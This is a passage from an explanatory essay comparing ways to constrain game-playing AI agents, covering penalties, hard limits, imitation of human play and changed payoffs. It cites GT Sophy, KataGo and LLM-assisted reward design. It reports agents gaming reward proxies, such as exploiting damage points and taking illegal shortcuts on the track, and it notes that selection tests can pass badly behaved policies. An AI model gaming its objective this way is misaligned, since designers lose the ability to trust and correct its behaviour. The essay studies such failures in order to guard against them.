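### How the four methods compare

| Method | What it can restore | Known effect on playing strength | How it tends to fail |
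|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Harm that the program can detect and price | GT Sophy still beat champions, but nobody isolated the cost | Aggression if too low, timidity if too high |
| Hard limit | Rules that designers can state exactly | No published comparison for the X-62A | Missing rules, and play right at the edge |
| Human-like play | Habits that nobody has written down | A weak pull may help, a strong one costs points | Copies bad habits and discourages new ideas |
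| Different payoff | A reason to prefer peace | Not comparable, because the game has no winner | Aggressors exploit players that disarm carelessly |

The choice depends on what the objective left out. A penalty suits losses that are sometimes worth accepting, such as the units in plan A. A limit suits conduct that no victory would justify, if the simulator can detect it. Human play is most useful when the agent must work with partners who expect certain customs. Of the four, only a different payoff makes peace valuable in itself, but it changes the game the agent learns.

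Designers can also combine methods. GT Sophy's team used penalties during training, then filtered thousands of saved policies by speed, collisions and other measures. A committee reviewed the best of them, and test drivers raced against the finalists.

### Is every added term another loophole?

Collision penalties and points for disarming are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the sportsmanship and peace that designers want. An agent may exploit them as the SMAC agents exploited damage points. On this view, each term a designer adds to a reward gives the agent something else to exploit.

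The risk raised in the objection is real, but an objective that counts only defeat is also a proxy. It gives no penalty for losing a unit, so adding even a rough penalty can be an improvement for designers who care about their units.

The type of term added to the reward also matters. An agent can exploit a bonus by collecting it repeatedly. With a penalty, the worst it can do is avoid it by doing too little, as the timid drivers did. Potential-based shaping avoids both problems because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but for the same reason it can't give an agent a new objective.

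A stronger reply is that designers can test a proxy and revise it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked a language model to write reward functions for an agent that should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents and picked the best, a person commented on how it drove, and the first model used the comments to write new reward functions.

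All ten runs of the whole process produced a final agent that met the standard for clean driving, and three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten agents met the standard. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that revision works much better when a person watches what the agent does, although all the human comments came from one of the researchers.

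The standard consisted of two proxies for fair driving, the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the track. Ma and colleagues found the second necessary because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, which measuring contact alone would have missed. An agent could presumably pass both tests and still drive unfairly in another way.

There is also no perfect judge of which agent is better. When people who knew the game compared pairs of agents, they agreed with one another 79% of the time. The model used to pick the best agents matched their judgments 74% of the time, so it was almost as good a judge as another person, but any two judges would disagree about a substantial share of the pairs.

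Testing also becomes less reliable when designers use the same test to choose among many agents. If a badly behaved policy has a 1% chance of passing, about ten of every thousand such policies will pass, and the designers may pick one of them. They need a final check that they didn't use for selection, preferably run by people who are trying to make the agent misbehave. KataGo's developers built a defence that stopped the known attack, but it failed when other researchers trained a new attack.

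An objective is easiest to revise when mistakes are easy to see and have minor consequences. Sony could revise its objective and run another race whenever stewards disliked the last one. A military planner can do the same in a simulator, but only for harms that the simulator represents.
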